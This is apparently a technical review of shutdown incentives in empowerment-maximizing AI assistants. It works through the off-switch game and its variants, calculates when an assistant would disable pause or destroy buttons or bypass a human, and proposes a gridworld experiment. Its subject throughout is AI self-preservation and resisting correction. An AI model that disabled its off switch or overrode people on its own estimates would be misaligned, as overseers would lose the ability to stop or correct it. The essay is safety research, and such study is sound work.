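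Part of the proposition still holds after the correction. The assistant finds permanent shutdown much harder to accept than a pause, and it keeps a pause button when its help is modest or pauses are rare. But the claim that it keeps the pause button under most settings now depends on how strongly the objective penalizes low power. With p = 0.05, having only the pause button is better than having no buttons only up to the following losses (own calculation).

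| ξη | Largest d at which the pause button stays |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20.2 bits |
| 0.1 | 12.9 bits |
| 0.5 | 6.5 bits |
| 1 | 4.4 bits |
| 2 | 3.0 bits |

The published condition is therefore a good guide only when ξη is close to zero, where the objective behaves like a plain sum of bits. In their 2025 simulations, Heitzig and Potham used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, values that allow a loss of about 4.2 bits (own calculation).

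A designer could lower η and leave ξ at 1. This would help the pause button without weakening the protection of the least powerful people against everyone else. But the assistant would become more willing to put the principal through bad periods in exchange for good ones, which η was meant to prevent.

The 2025 example also needs correcting. In it, the principal can attain 100 goals with the assistant active, and each button adds one more. With γ = 0.99, ξη = 1 and both press chances at 1%, Heitzig and Potham concluded that the assistant would disable both buttons only if the principal alone could attain at most about 1 goal. Re-solving the model puts that threshold at about 49 goals. If the principal alone can attain 10, the total penalty is 1.00 with no buttons, 1.07 with the pause button and 5.50 with both (own calculation). So in this version, even an assistant that only slightly more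 than doubles the number of goals the principal can attain would disable both buttons.

### Whether refusal is a fault

Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility among their assistant's likely behaviours, mainly because it would ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, but they also list protecting its own existence. An assistant that disables its destroy button fails Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility, because it neither tolerates being turned off nor preserves people's ability to turn it off. Heitzig and Potham's defence is that the assistant refuses to be turned off only when refusing raises human power.

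In the model, with d = 10, p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the principal loses an average of 4.7 plain bits of power per step, weighted by the discount, if the assistant is forced to keep a working destroy button in addition to its pause button (own calculation). That is nearly half the value of the assistant's help.

But all of this loss comes from the principal's own button presses. The objective assigns them 1 bit for being able to destroy the assistant. Once they do it, the objective counts the power they lost but not the fact that they got what they wanted. Selling a car also leaves the seller with fewer options, at least in transport, but stopping the sale wouldn't normally be considered a favour. The case for refusal is stronger when the press is an accident, or when the principal doesn't understand what they are about to lose.

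Asking for confirmation is a milder response to accidental presses than disabling the button. In another proposition, Heitzig and Potham consider a principal who orders one of two tasks and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. With γₕ = 0.99, the assistant asks for confirmation once and then obeys. The button model leaves out this option. Suppose that accidental presses of the destroy button occur once in 100 steps, and that the button works only after two presses in a row. If the accidents are independent, they would destroy the assistant about once in 10,000 steps. With d = 4 and p = 0.05, the assistant would then keep the button under either version of the calculation (own calculation). Confirmation does not reduce deliberate presses, so an assistant that expected many of those would still disable the button.

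Some philosophers doubt that an assistant should always obey. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. An assistant steadying a ladder shouldn't let go the moment the principal on top brushes against the pause button. Thorstad asks for agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and don't try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He is most concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

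With an accurate model of the world, Heitzig and Potham's assistant would probably meet this standard. If staying active would lead to a catastrophe, the principal would have more power with the assistant off. The loss from shutdown would then be negative, so the assistant would have a reason to keep the button working, or even to encourage the principal to press it. Thorstad deliberately allows such encouragement, although some other definitions of the shutdown problem forbid it.

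The problem is that the assistant itself judges which circumstances it is in. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the world model, or in choosing the list of possible goals, could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate picture and lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent testers to try to make the whole approach fail.

The choice of goal list alone can determine whether the assistant disables a button. Suppose the principal can attain 4 goals alone and 60 more with the assistant's help, so that d, the loss from shutdown, is 4 bits. If the list's author splits each of the 60 into 16 minor variants, the principal can attain 964 goals with help and still only 4 without it. The loss rises to 7.9 bits, although nothing in the principal's life has changed. At p = 0.05 and ξη = 1, the assistant would keep its pause button with the original list and disable it with the longer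 one (own calculation).

Refusal can also make errors harder to discover. The assistant gets its best evidence about how well the principal manages alone from times when it is off, and about how often they would press a button from leaving the button in place. An assistant that disables both buttons because it has underestimated x or overestimated p loses evidence that might have corrected it, and in the model it then keeps them disabled for good. This is a strong reason to distrust refusals that rest on the assistant's own estimates, even if some refusals would be right.

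A request to shut down could be evidence of an error. Thorstad makes this point against a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request should make the agent think that carrying on is more likely to end badly, and many agents would then prefer to be off. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would have another reason to comply, because it would consider tampering with the button worse after a request than without one.

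Heitzig and Potham's assistant cannot have that further reason, since its objective does not include what people actually prefer. The only weight it gives the principal's wish to destroy it is the 1 bit it assigns to the button. It could still treat a request as evidence about power, and its aversion to low power would then favour shutdown. Suppose the principal has 10 bits alone and 20 with a sound assistant, but would have none with a faulty one. An assistant that counted plain bits would accept permanent shutdown only if it thought a fault more likely than not. Heitzig and Potham's assistant, with ξη = 1, would accept once the chance of a fault exceeded about 1 in 1,025 (own calculation).

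This requires a world model in which people are more likely to press the button when something has gone wrong. The published model has no such link, because p and q are the same whether the assistant is helping or doing harm. Even with the link, the assistant would have no reason to shut down if it could tell that the principal pressed the button only because they no longer wanted the help.

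## Deference in the off-switch game compared with empowerment

Suppose a robot is trying to do what its principal wants but isn't sure what that is. If the principal switches it off, that is evidence that the principal didn't want what the robot was about to do, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. An empowerment maximizer receives the same evidence, but its objective gives it no reason to act on that evidence.

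### Three moves and their payoffs

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, which is U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

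| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. A robot that waits therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

Acting at once is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

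Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, which is the average harm the human prevents (0.4 × 10).

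This gain depends on a link between the press and U. If the human pressed at random with a chance of 0.4, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which is less than the 2 the robot would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. When presses are random, the value of waiting lies between 0 and the value of acting, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The models of the switch and the two buttons discussed earlier treat presses as random, which is one reason they produce resistance.

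### The same decision with bits instead of utility

Treating presses as random is not the only reason an empowerment maximizer may resist being shut down. Suppose one is in the same situation, and its action raises the principal's power from 2 bits to 6, whether or not the principal likes the result. It expects the principal to press the switch with probability 0.4, and it scores each move by the bits that move adds, including the value of having the switch, b, which is at most 1 bit (own calculation).

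| Move | Robot in the off-switch game (utility) | Empowerment maximizer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | 2 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 2.4, plus at most 1 for the switch |

The robot in the off-switch game waits, whereas the empowerment maximizer disables the switch, leaving its principal with an average utility of 2 instead of 6. Even if the switch were worth a full bit of empowerment, the empowerment maximizer would wait only if it thought the chance of a press was below one in four, about the same limit as for the pause button earlier.

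The empowerment maximizer may know that a press means the action would reduce the principal's utility by 10 units. But the action would still add 4 bits of empowerment, just as it would have before the press. Information helps a decision-maker only if it could change their decision, and nothing the assistant could learn about the principal's wishes would change this one. Understanding those wishes better could even make matters worse, because the assistant could leave the switch working most of the time and disable it shortly before the principal was likely to use it.

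### People who want fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. A gambler asks a casino to turn them away, and someone joining a silent retreat hands over their phone. Even an ordinary purchase uses up options. A couple with enough savings for any one of 16 trips has 4 bits of choice about where to go, and none after paying for one. An assistant that scores their power after the purchase has a reason to stop them from booking, however much they want to go.

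Heitzig and Potham's measure handles part of this problem, because their assistant eventually obeys an irreversible order instead of preserving the choice forever. But the measure penalizes long menus only for the mistakes they cause, so it does not count the preference of a person who chooses flawlessly but would like a shorter menu.

One defence of empowerment is that it matters most over the long run. Whatever people turn out to want in 20 years, they will probably be better placed to get it if they have money, health and freedom of movement. A designer could therefore use learned preferences for the near future and empowerment for everything beyond it, which would let the couple take their trip. But the designer would have to decide where the near future ends. If the boundary comes too early, the assistant protects trivial options against things people want to do next week. The assistant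 would have to know what people will want years ahead if the boundary comes too late. An assistant that looked only at the distant future would favour saving over spending for as long as the principal lived.

The defence is weakest when someone wants to give up nearly everything, such as a patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment. A defender can reply that such wishes often come from pain or depression, and that most people would rather have relief. That is a good reason to offer help in a crisis, and to distrust a system that helps people act on every wish immediately. But it doesn't apply to a patient who has had good care and has thought about the decision for months. An empowerment maximizer can't tell the two cases apart, because it counts the options each person would lose and ignores what either wants.

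A principal who switches off the assistant may want privacy, or may want to write their own letters even though they will be worse. In the off-switch game, such wishes are part of the principal's utility U and can be enough to make shutdown the better outcome.

### Doubt about whether the action helps

An empowerment maximizer can still have a reason to wait if it is unsure about something its objective counts. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, with bits of power in place of utility. Suppose the principal has 6 bits, and the assistant's action has a 0.6 chance of raising this to 10 and a 0.4 chance of lowering it to 2. Acting at once adds an average of 2.4 − 1.6, or 0.8 bits. If the principal presses the switch in exactly the harmful cases, waiting adds an average of 2.4 bits, so the assistant waits even if it places no value on the switch itself (own calculation).

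The result depends on why the principal presses the switch. Suppose they press it when they dislike what the assistant is doing, regardless of whether the action raises or lowers their power. The chance of a press is still 0.4, but a press now blocks helpful and harmful actions alike. Waiting adds only 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 bits, so the assistant acts at once unless the switch is worth more than 0.32 bits to it.

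Real principals would probably press the off switch for a mixture of reasons. Leaving aside the value of the switch itself, waiting beats acting when the actions the principal blocks would have reduced the principal's power on average. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, more than half of all presses must block harmful actions. The assistant tolerates fewer presses that block helpful actions as it becomes more confident that its action would help. If it is 60% sure, a principal who stops every harmful action could also stop up to two-thirds of the helpful ones before the assistant would rather bypass the principal. If it is 95% sure, that limit falls to about one helpful action in 19 (own calculation).

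Doubt about options may also be easier for an assistant to resolve than doubt about preferences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, note that the robot may process data faster and more rationally than the human, but that the human knows their own utility by definition. People don't have the same advantage with their options, which depend on things like prices, laws and locked doors. A capable assistant could check many of these, and might then regard a press of the off switch as poor evidence about them. The principal would still know some relevant facts better, such as which stairs hurt their knee or how much of their old job they remember, so an assistant that estimated the principal's unaided power would have good reason to listen to them about it.

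### Adding beliefs about goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring a middle way between pure empowerment and the assistance game. The assistant would start out ignorant of the principal's goals and update its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Its measure of power would then weight each goal g by its current probability, P(g):

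I = log₂ (sum over all goals of P(g) × C(g)^ζ)

C(g) is still the principal's discounted chance of attaining goal g. If all goals are equally probable, this measure ranks situations exactly as the original does. As the assistant learns, it gives less weight to goals that the principal probably doesn't have.

This change can make the assistant prefer to be off. Suppose the list has 65 goals. The principal can attain 4 of them alone and another 60 with the assistant's help, and the last goal is that the assistant be off. Ignoring delays and mistakes, the principal can attain 64 goals with the assistant running and 5 with it off. If all 65 are equally probable, shutdown loses log₂(64/5), or 3.7 bits. If the principal then presses the switch and the assistant raises the probability of the last goal to 90%, with the other 10% spread evenly over the rest, shutdown gains 3.2 bits. Shutdown becomes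 the better option once the probability of the last goal exceeds about 48% (own calculation).

The example works only because the list includes the goal that the assistant be off. Without that goal, the assistant would have to explain the press in some other way. It might conclude that the principal probably wants one of the four things they can do alone. If it gave those four a combined probability of 90%, the loss from shutdown would fall from 4 bits to 0.15, but the assistant would still count it as a loss.

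Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the assistant learns and unlearns goals, so that a designer could choose any point between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. Both rates affect shutdown. An assistant that learns quickly can mistake a single accidental action for a firm wish. An assistant that unlearns quickly copes better with people who change their minds, but it forgets what they have told it. If the principal in the example tells the assistant to stay on standby, and the assistant's beliefs then move 5% of the way back to even odds at each step, after 13 steps it would again calculate that the principal was better off with it running (own calculation).

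### Humans who make mistakes

If an assistant defers because it is uncertain about preferences, its deference also depends on the other assumptions of the off-switch game, most obviously that the human chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it properly, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

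In the earlier case, with +10 and −10, suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, compared with 2 for acting, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.4. In general, when the stakes are equal and the action is more likely to help than harm, the robot waits only if the human's chance of error is lower than the chance that the action is bad (own calculation). A robot that was 95% sure of its action would act without waiting for a human who erred more than 5% of the time.

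People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a person with a curve along which the chance of allowing the action rises smoothly with U. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that waiting beats the better of the other two moves by

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is any case in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Greater uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, as long as the human's choices respond to U.

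Wängberg and colleagues drop the bell curve and the particular pattern of mistakes. They show that five numbers are enough to determine the robot's best move, whatever its beliefs look like:

- the chance that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the chance that the human chooses correctly if it is good
- the chance that the human chooses correctly if it is bad

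The robot can work out from these numbers that waiting is better than acting when the harm it expects the human to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects the human to block. (One formula in the paper's main theorem uses the probability that the human catches a bad action where it should use the probability that the human misses one, but the proof uses the correct probability.) For example, if the human approves 90% of good actions and stops only half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 5.4 − 2 = 3.4, compared with 2 for acting. If the human approves only half of the good actions as well, waiting is worth 1 and the robot acts (own calculation). Missed harms make waiting less valuable but never, on their own, worse than acting, whereas a human who often blocks good actions gives the robot a reason to bypass the human.

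*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will defer and keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper also warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty.

Designers have a reason to limit a robot's uncertainty, even though uncertainty can make it more deferential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful to the customer, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would therefore have a commercial reason to make them more certain, and less deferential, than a designer who cared only about the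 off switch would want.

### Uncertainty about the wrong things

A robot can be uncertain about an action's value and still rule out the true value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a robot that may have a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of robots, the reward function has a plus sign where it needs a minus, so these robots calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

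A faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, but it prefers the risky action under both possibilities, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the true value is −50. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the game can yield at best. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason it ignores other advice.

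If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can secure an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Carey also tries giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the command would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the command if doing so would increase its reward even slightly.

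Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The objection is serious because people need the button most when the designers have made a mistake they didn't foresee. It also applies when the assistant's doubt is about options. The assistant might be unsure whether its action will add 4 bits or 2 while its list of goals is badly wrong, and it would not question the list however many times people pressed the button.

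### What each side knows

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, allow each side to have private information. One of their examples is about deleting files. A human's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. Another program has written the code to delete the files. It is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

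| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Their best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human keeps the same policy and the average rises to 1.75. The assistant gives up some safe deference to use what it knows. It bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it fully shares, and knowingly accepts a loss of 1 whenever that human is running version 2.0.

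Garber and colleagues show that the side with more information can safely make the decision. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait for the human to decide, as in the original game, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows.

Garber and colleagues find cases where telling the human more makes the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the human can now make a finer judgement about one type of code, and the best plan uses that judgement and leaves the other type to the assistant.

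Garber and colleagues also say this might be worrying even though the human's average payoff goes up, because the payoffs in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, a person might accept slower file deletion in return for an assistant that always asks first, but the payoff table doesn't include that preference.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The most persistent objection to the off-switch game is that the robot's deference may be temporary. The robot defers because it has something to learn from the human, so it may stop once it has learned all it can. Garber and colleagues cite this as the "problem of fully updated deference", and their own results include a version of it. If the human can report everything they observe before the assistant moves, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant never waits.

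In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself whether to act.

In the running case, suppose the robot studies the human's past behaviour until it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the advantage of waiting has fallen from 4 to 0.1. If the human errs in more than one decision in 100, waiting becomes worse than acting (own calculation).

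If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing the human isn't obviously bad for them. Someone who errs one time in 20 would get better results on average if a robot that errs one time in 100 decided instead. They might still object to losing the decision, and a robot that had learned their preferences would take that into account. The danger comes from a robot that is just as confident but wrong, like Carey's, and the human cannot easily tell the two robots apart.

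From the start, an empowerment maximizer is in a similar position to a robot that fully knows the human's preferences, since nothing it could learn about those preferences would affect its choice. Unlike that robot, it may bypass the human without ever learning what they want.

### Whether a rational agent would want to learn

Philosophers have also questioned whether a rational robot must want the information that a human's decision provides. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the 1967 theorem behind the game, in which the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. His proof assumes that decision-makers maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly.

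Designers might not want the first assumption to hold. They might prefer an AI system that gives special weight to the worst case, as many people do, or one that can leave a probability vague when it has little evidence. Both kinds of agent sometimes rationally refuse free information. The first kind may do so because it gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it.

Real machines may be unable to satisfy the second assumption. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a large system will have to approximate it, and a sophisticated one would realize that its updating could go wrong. Neth points out that if an agent assigns any probability to such a failure, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. This removes the guarantee that the robot will defer, but it doesn't show that refusals would be common. How often the robot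 would refuse depends largely on how much it stands to gain by asking.

Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell to show how small that gain can be. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

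Neth's other objection is that the assistant might misunderstand the answer. Suppose it sometimes hears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes". With the first range, it should still ask unless it mishears more than about 31% of the time. With the second, it should book without asking if it mishears more than about once in 82 times (own calculation). So a slightly unreliable microphone could end deference in an assistant that was already 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, but it would have little effect on one with serious doubts.

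Good's theorem also assumes that learning does not change the decision-maker's utility function. Neth notes that a proposal might change what Alice wants, and that an assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. An empowerment maximizer lacks this incentive, because making the principal easier to please does not give them more options, but it still gains by making the principal less willing to press the switch.

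## What assistants trained on empowerment have and have not shown

Researchers have trained several assistants to raise a person's empowerment, and some of them work well. But the person cannot switch the assistant off in any of the experiments described below, so the claim that such an assistant would resist shutdown rests on theory.

An assistant can have an incentive to resist shutdown only if it plans several steps ahead, its training or the model it plans with includes its own shutdown, and its objective counts the power the principal has after a shutdown. The table applies these conditions to four systems from earlier sections and to the simulated assistants in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which were trained to help one person while another was present.

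| System | Looks several steps ahead | Shutdown in its training or model | Counts later power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Yes, with reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Myers and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ellis and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Heitzig and Potham | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the five assistants already take later power into account. To have an incentive to resist shutdown, they would need only an off switch and some way to interfere with it.

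### Two ways to estimate empowerment

Channel capacity is hard to compute because it requires a search over every way the person might choose among long sequences of actions. Du and colleagues used a substitute that takes less computation. They simulated a person acting at random from the current state and measured how widely the end states were spread. Someone hemmed in by blocks ends up close to where they started, so a robot that clears the blocks increases the spread. As far as Du and colleagues knew, this was the first method based on empowerment to successfully assist real people.

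The variance of the positions a person can reach can fall even as their empowerment rises. If they can reach only two squares, ten steps apart, the variance is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can also reach the nine squares between them, the variance falls to 10 but their empowerment rises to 3.46 bits (own calculation).

Unlike channel capacity, this measure could also fall if there is an off switch, because a simulated person who acts at random will sometimes press it. If they chose among five moves and the switch with equal probability, they would press it within ten steps in 84% of simulations (own calculation). If the assistant's help then stopped, the end states would usually be less spread out. The assistant could therefore have a reason to remove the switch even if it optimized only for the present step and no real person ever pressed the switch.

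In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues estimated empowerment by contrastive learning. They trained a neural network to distinguish real pairs, each consisting of a person's action and a state that followed it, from mismatched ones. The more the person's actions shape what happens later, the easier the pairs are to tell apart, so the network's success indicates how much influence the person has. This method is practical in larger environments, but Myers and colleagues tested it only with simulated people, who may not behave as real people do.

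### A language model that finishes predictable text

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a method called Empower, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They reason that programmers have little influence over what happens next while writing routine code that anyone would write in much the same way, so the assistant should write that code for them.

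To make a training example, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the next stretch of the program is, given only the text so far. The method selects the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write only that stretch.

Suppose the next four tokens, or fragments of text, have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 95% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 88%, and all four together 44%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer (own calculation). Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 80% in their simulations but lowered it to about 6% for their study with people, a setting that participants in a pilot had liked.

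Empower is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in these experiments it learned from a language model's attempts at 4,138 programming-contest problems. The same model, Gemma, also played the programmer in the main simulations. Empower raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that used ordinary fine-tuning.

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then with two assistants for 15 minutes each. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

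Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. The p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031 (own calculation). Participants also accepted the Empower assistant's suggestions at a 31% higher rate (8.08%, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant). But the Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other made about 333, so each participant accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the Empower assistant and 21 from the other on average (own calculation).

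The Empower assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. The study is therefore fair evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts them less, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the method. A comparison with a baseline that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would have tested whether the method had any benefit beyond interrupting less.

Empower gives an assistant no reason to resist shutdown. Its measure of empowerment uses a discount factor of zero, and it trains the assistant only to reproduce text. If programmers predictably closed the assistant at a certain point in their work, the same method could teach it to close itself. In the simulations, the programmer can end the session by choosing to finish, and the assistant has no action that could prevent this.

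Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent. They say their own methods don't pose this risk because those methods focus on collaboration between people and AI. Their conclusion is reasonable for Empower, but their reason is not enough, because an assistant that seeks only its principal's power can still have a motive to stay on. They expect their approach to extend to assistants that take predictable actions for people, so later versions may need a separate check.

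### A robot that fetches a key and moves aside

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small gridworld. A locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot did not know about the green square and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave given each goal, and then learned which of its actions would give the person the most power over time, with a discount factor of 0.99.

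In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps. Its moving away is encouraging, because a robot standing in the doorway would have blocked the person it had just helped. All five runs used the same map, so they show that the objective can produce cooperative behaviour, but not how often it would on other maps.

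Even with an off switch, this map would have been a poor test of resistance to shutdown, because once the door is open, the person can walk through it whether or not the robot is running. The loss from shutdown, d, then falls to almost nothing, and so does the robot's incentive to stay on. The robot would have had a substantial reason to resist only if the person might have pressed the switch before it unlocked the door.

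Heitzig and Potham analysed their pause and destroy buttons only on paper. In their 2026 paper, they leave experimental validation to a companion paper.

### People whom the objective leaves out

Yang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence of what can happen to people whose power is not part of the assistant's objective. In their gridworlds, a user and a bystander each try to reach their own squares, and an assistant can move boxes that block the way. The assistant learns to maximize the discounted sum of the user's empowerment, and its objective does not include the bystander's.

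Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's total empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander was worse off in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. They counted any drop, however small, so these figures don't show how much bystanders typically lost. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same.

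The assistant didn't need to be hostile to the bystander to harm them. A technician who comes to unplug somebody else's assistant would be in a similar position, except that the assistant would gain something by obstructing the technician.

Yang and colleagues' objective is also close to the plain sum of bits that produces the shutdown incentive. The main difference is that they use effective empowerment, which counts an option only to the extent that the person uses it. Under a one-step version of this measure, a switch that the person presses once in 1,000 steps adds at most 0.011 bits per step. With d = 4 and γ = 0.99, the expected loss from permanent shutdown is 0.396 bits per step, about 35 times as much. If the person presses once in a million steps, the loss is still more than 18 times the gain (own calculation). Such an assistant would tolerate almost no risk of permanent shutdown,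 because leaving a rarely used switch in place adds so little to its objective.

### A small experiment with an off switch

Researchers have reported that some language models interfere with shutdown in tests, but these results are not evidence about empowerment objectives, because nobody had trained those models to maximize empowerment. A direct test of an empowerment objective could be much simpler.

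The experiment needs a gridworld in which the assistant's help ends when it is shut down. For example, a door could stay open only while the assistant is running. With 4 squares on the person's side and 60 beyond the door, the person has 2 bits of empowerment with the assistant off and 6 with it on, ignoring delays and mistakes. Shutdown then reduces the person's empowerment by 4 bits, and the experimenter can change that amount by moving the wall.

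A button on the person's side turns the assistant off. In one version the shutdown is permanent, and a scripted person presses the button with probability q at each step. In the other it is a pause, and the script pauses the assistant with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps. The assistant can cover the button at any step before a press. The button counts for 1 bit in the objective, as in the earlier examples.

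The table gives the highest probability of a press at which the assistant should leave the button uncovered. "Plain sum" is an objective that adds up bits. "Penalty" is Heitzig and Potham's objective with ξη = 1, which gives extra weight to times of low power (own calculation).

| d | γ | Pause, plain sum | Pause, penalty | Shutdown, plain sum | Shutdown, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.9 | 56% | 37% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
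| 4 bits | 0.9 | 28% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 0.37% |
| 8 bits | 0.9 | 14% | 0.44% | 1.4% | 0.022% |
| 4 bits | 0.99 | 25% | 6.7% | 0.25% | 0.034% |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 should make the assistant about 11 times less tolerant of permanent shutdown but barely change how it treats a pause button. The experiment could also show whether the approximate conditions in Heitzig and Potham's proof describe a system trained on their actual objective. With d = 8 and p = 5%, those conditions imply that the assistant leaves the pause button alone, but the objective's penalty implies that it covers the button.

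The simulation must keep running after a shutdown, or the results would be meaningless. Programmers often end a training episode when the agent can no longer act, which in effect scores every later step as zero. An assistant that added up bits would then treat shutdown as a loss of all 6 bits instead of 4. One that added up penalties would treat shutdown as the end of all penalties and have a reason to get itself switched off.

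Three controls would help rule out other explanations. If the assistant also covers a disconnected button, it isn't doing so to stay on. The assistant should leave the button alone if the door stays open by itself, which makes d zero, or if γ is zero.

Starting with γ = 0.9 would be sensible, because the thresholds are higher and the assistant would experience more presses during training. At the lowest threshold in the table, a million steps would include only about 218 presses. An assistant that sometimes picks lower-scoring actions, as Heitzig and Potham recommend, would occasionally cover the button even without an incentive to do so. The experimenter should therefore compare how often the assistant covers it at values well above and well below each threshold.

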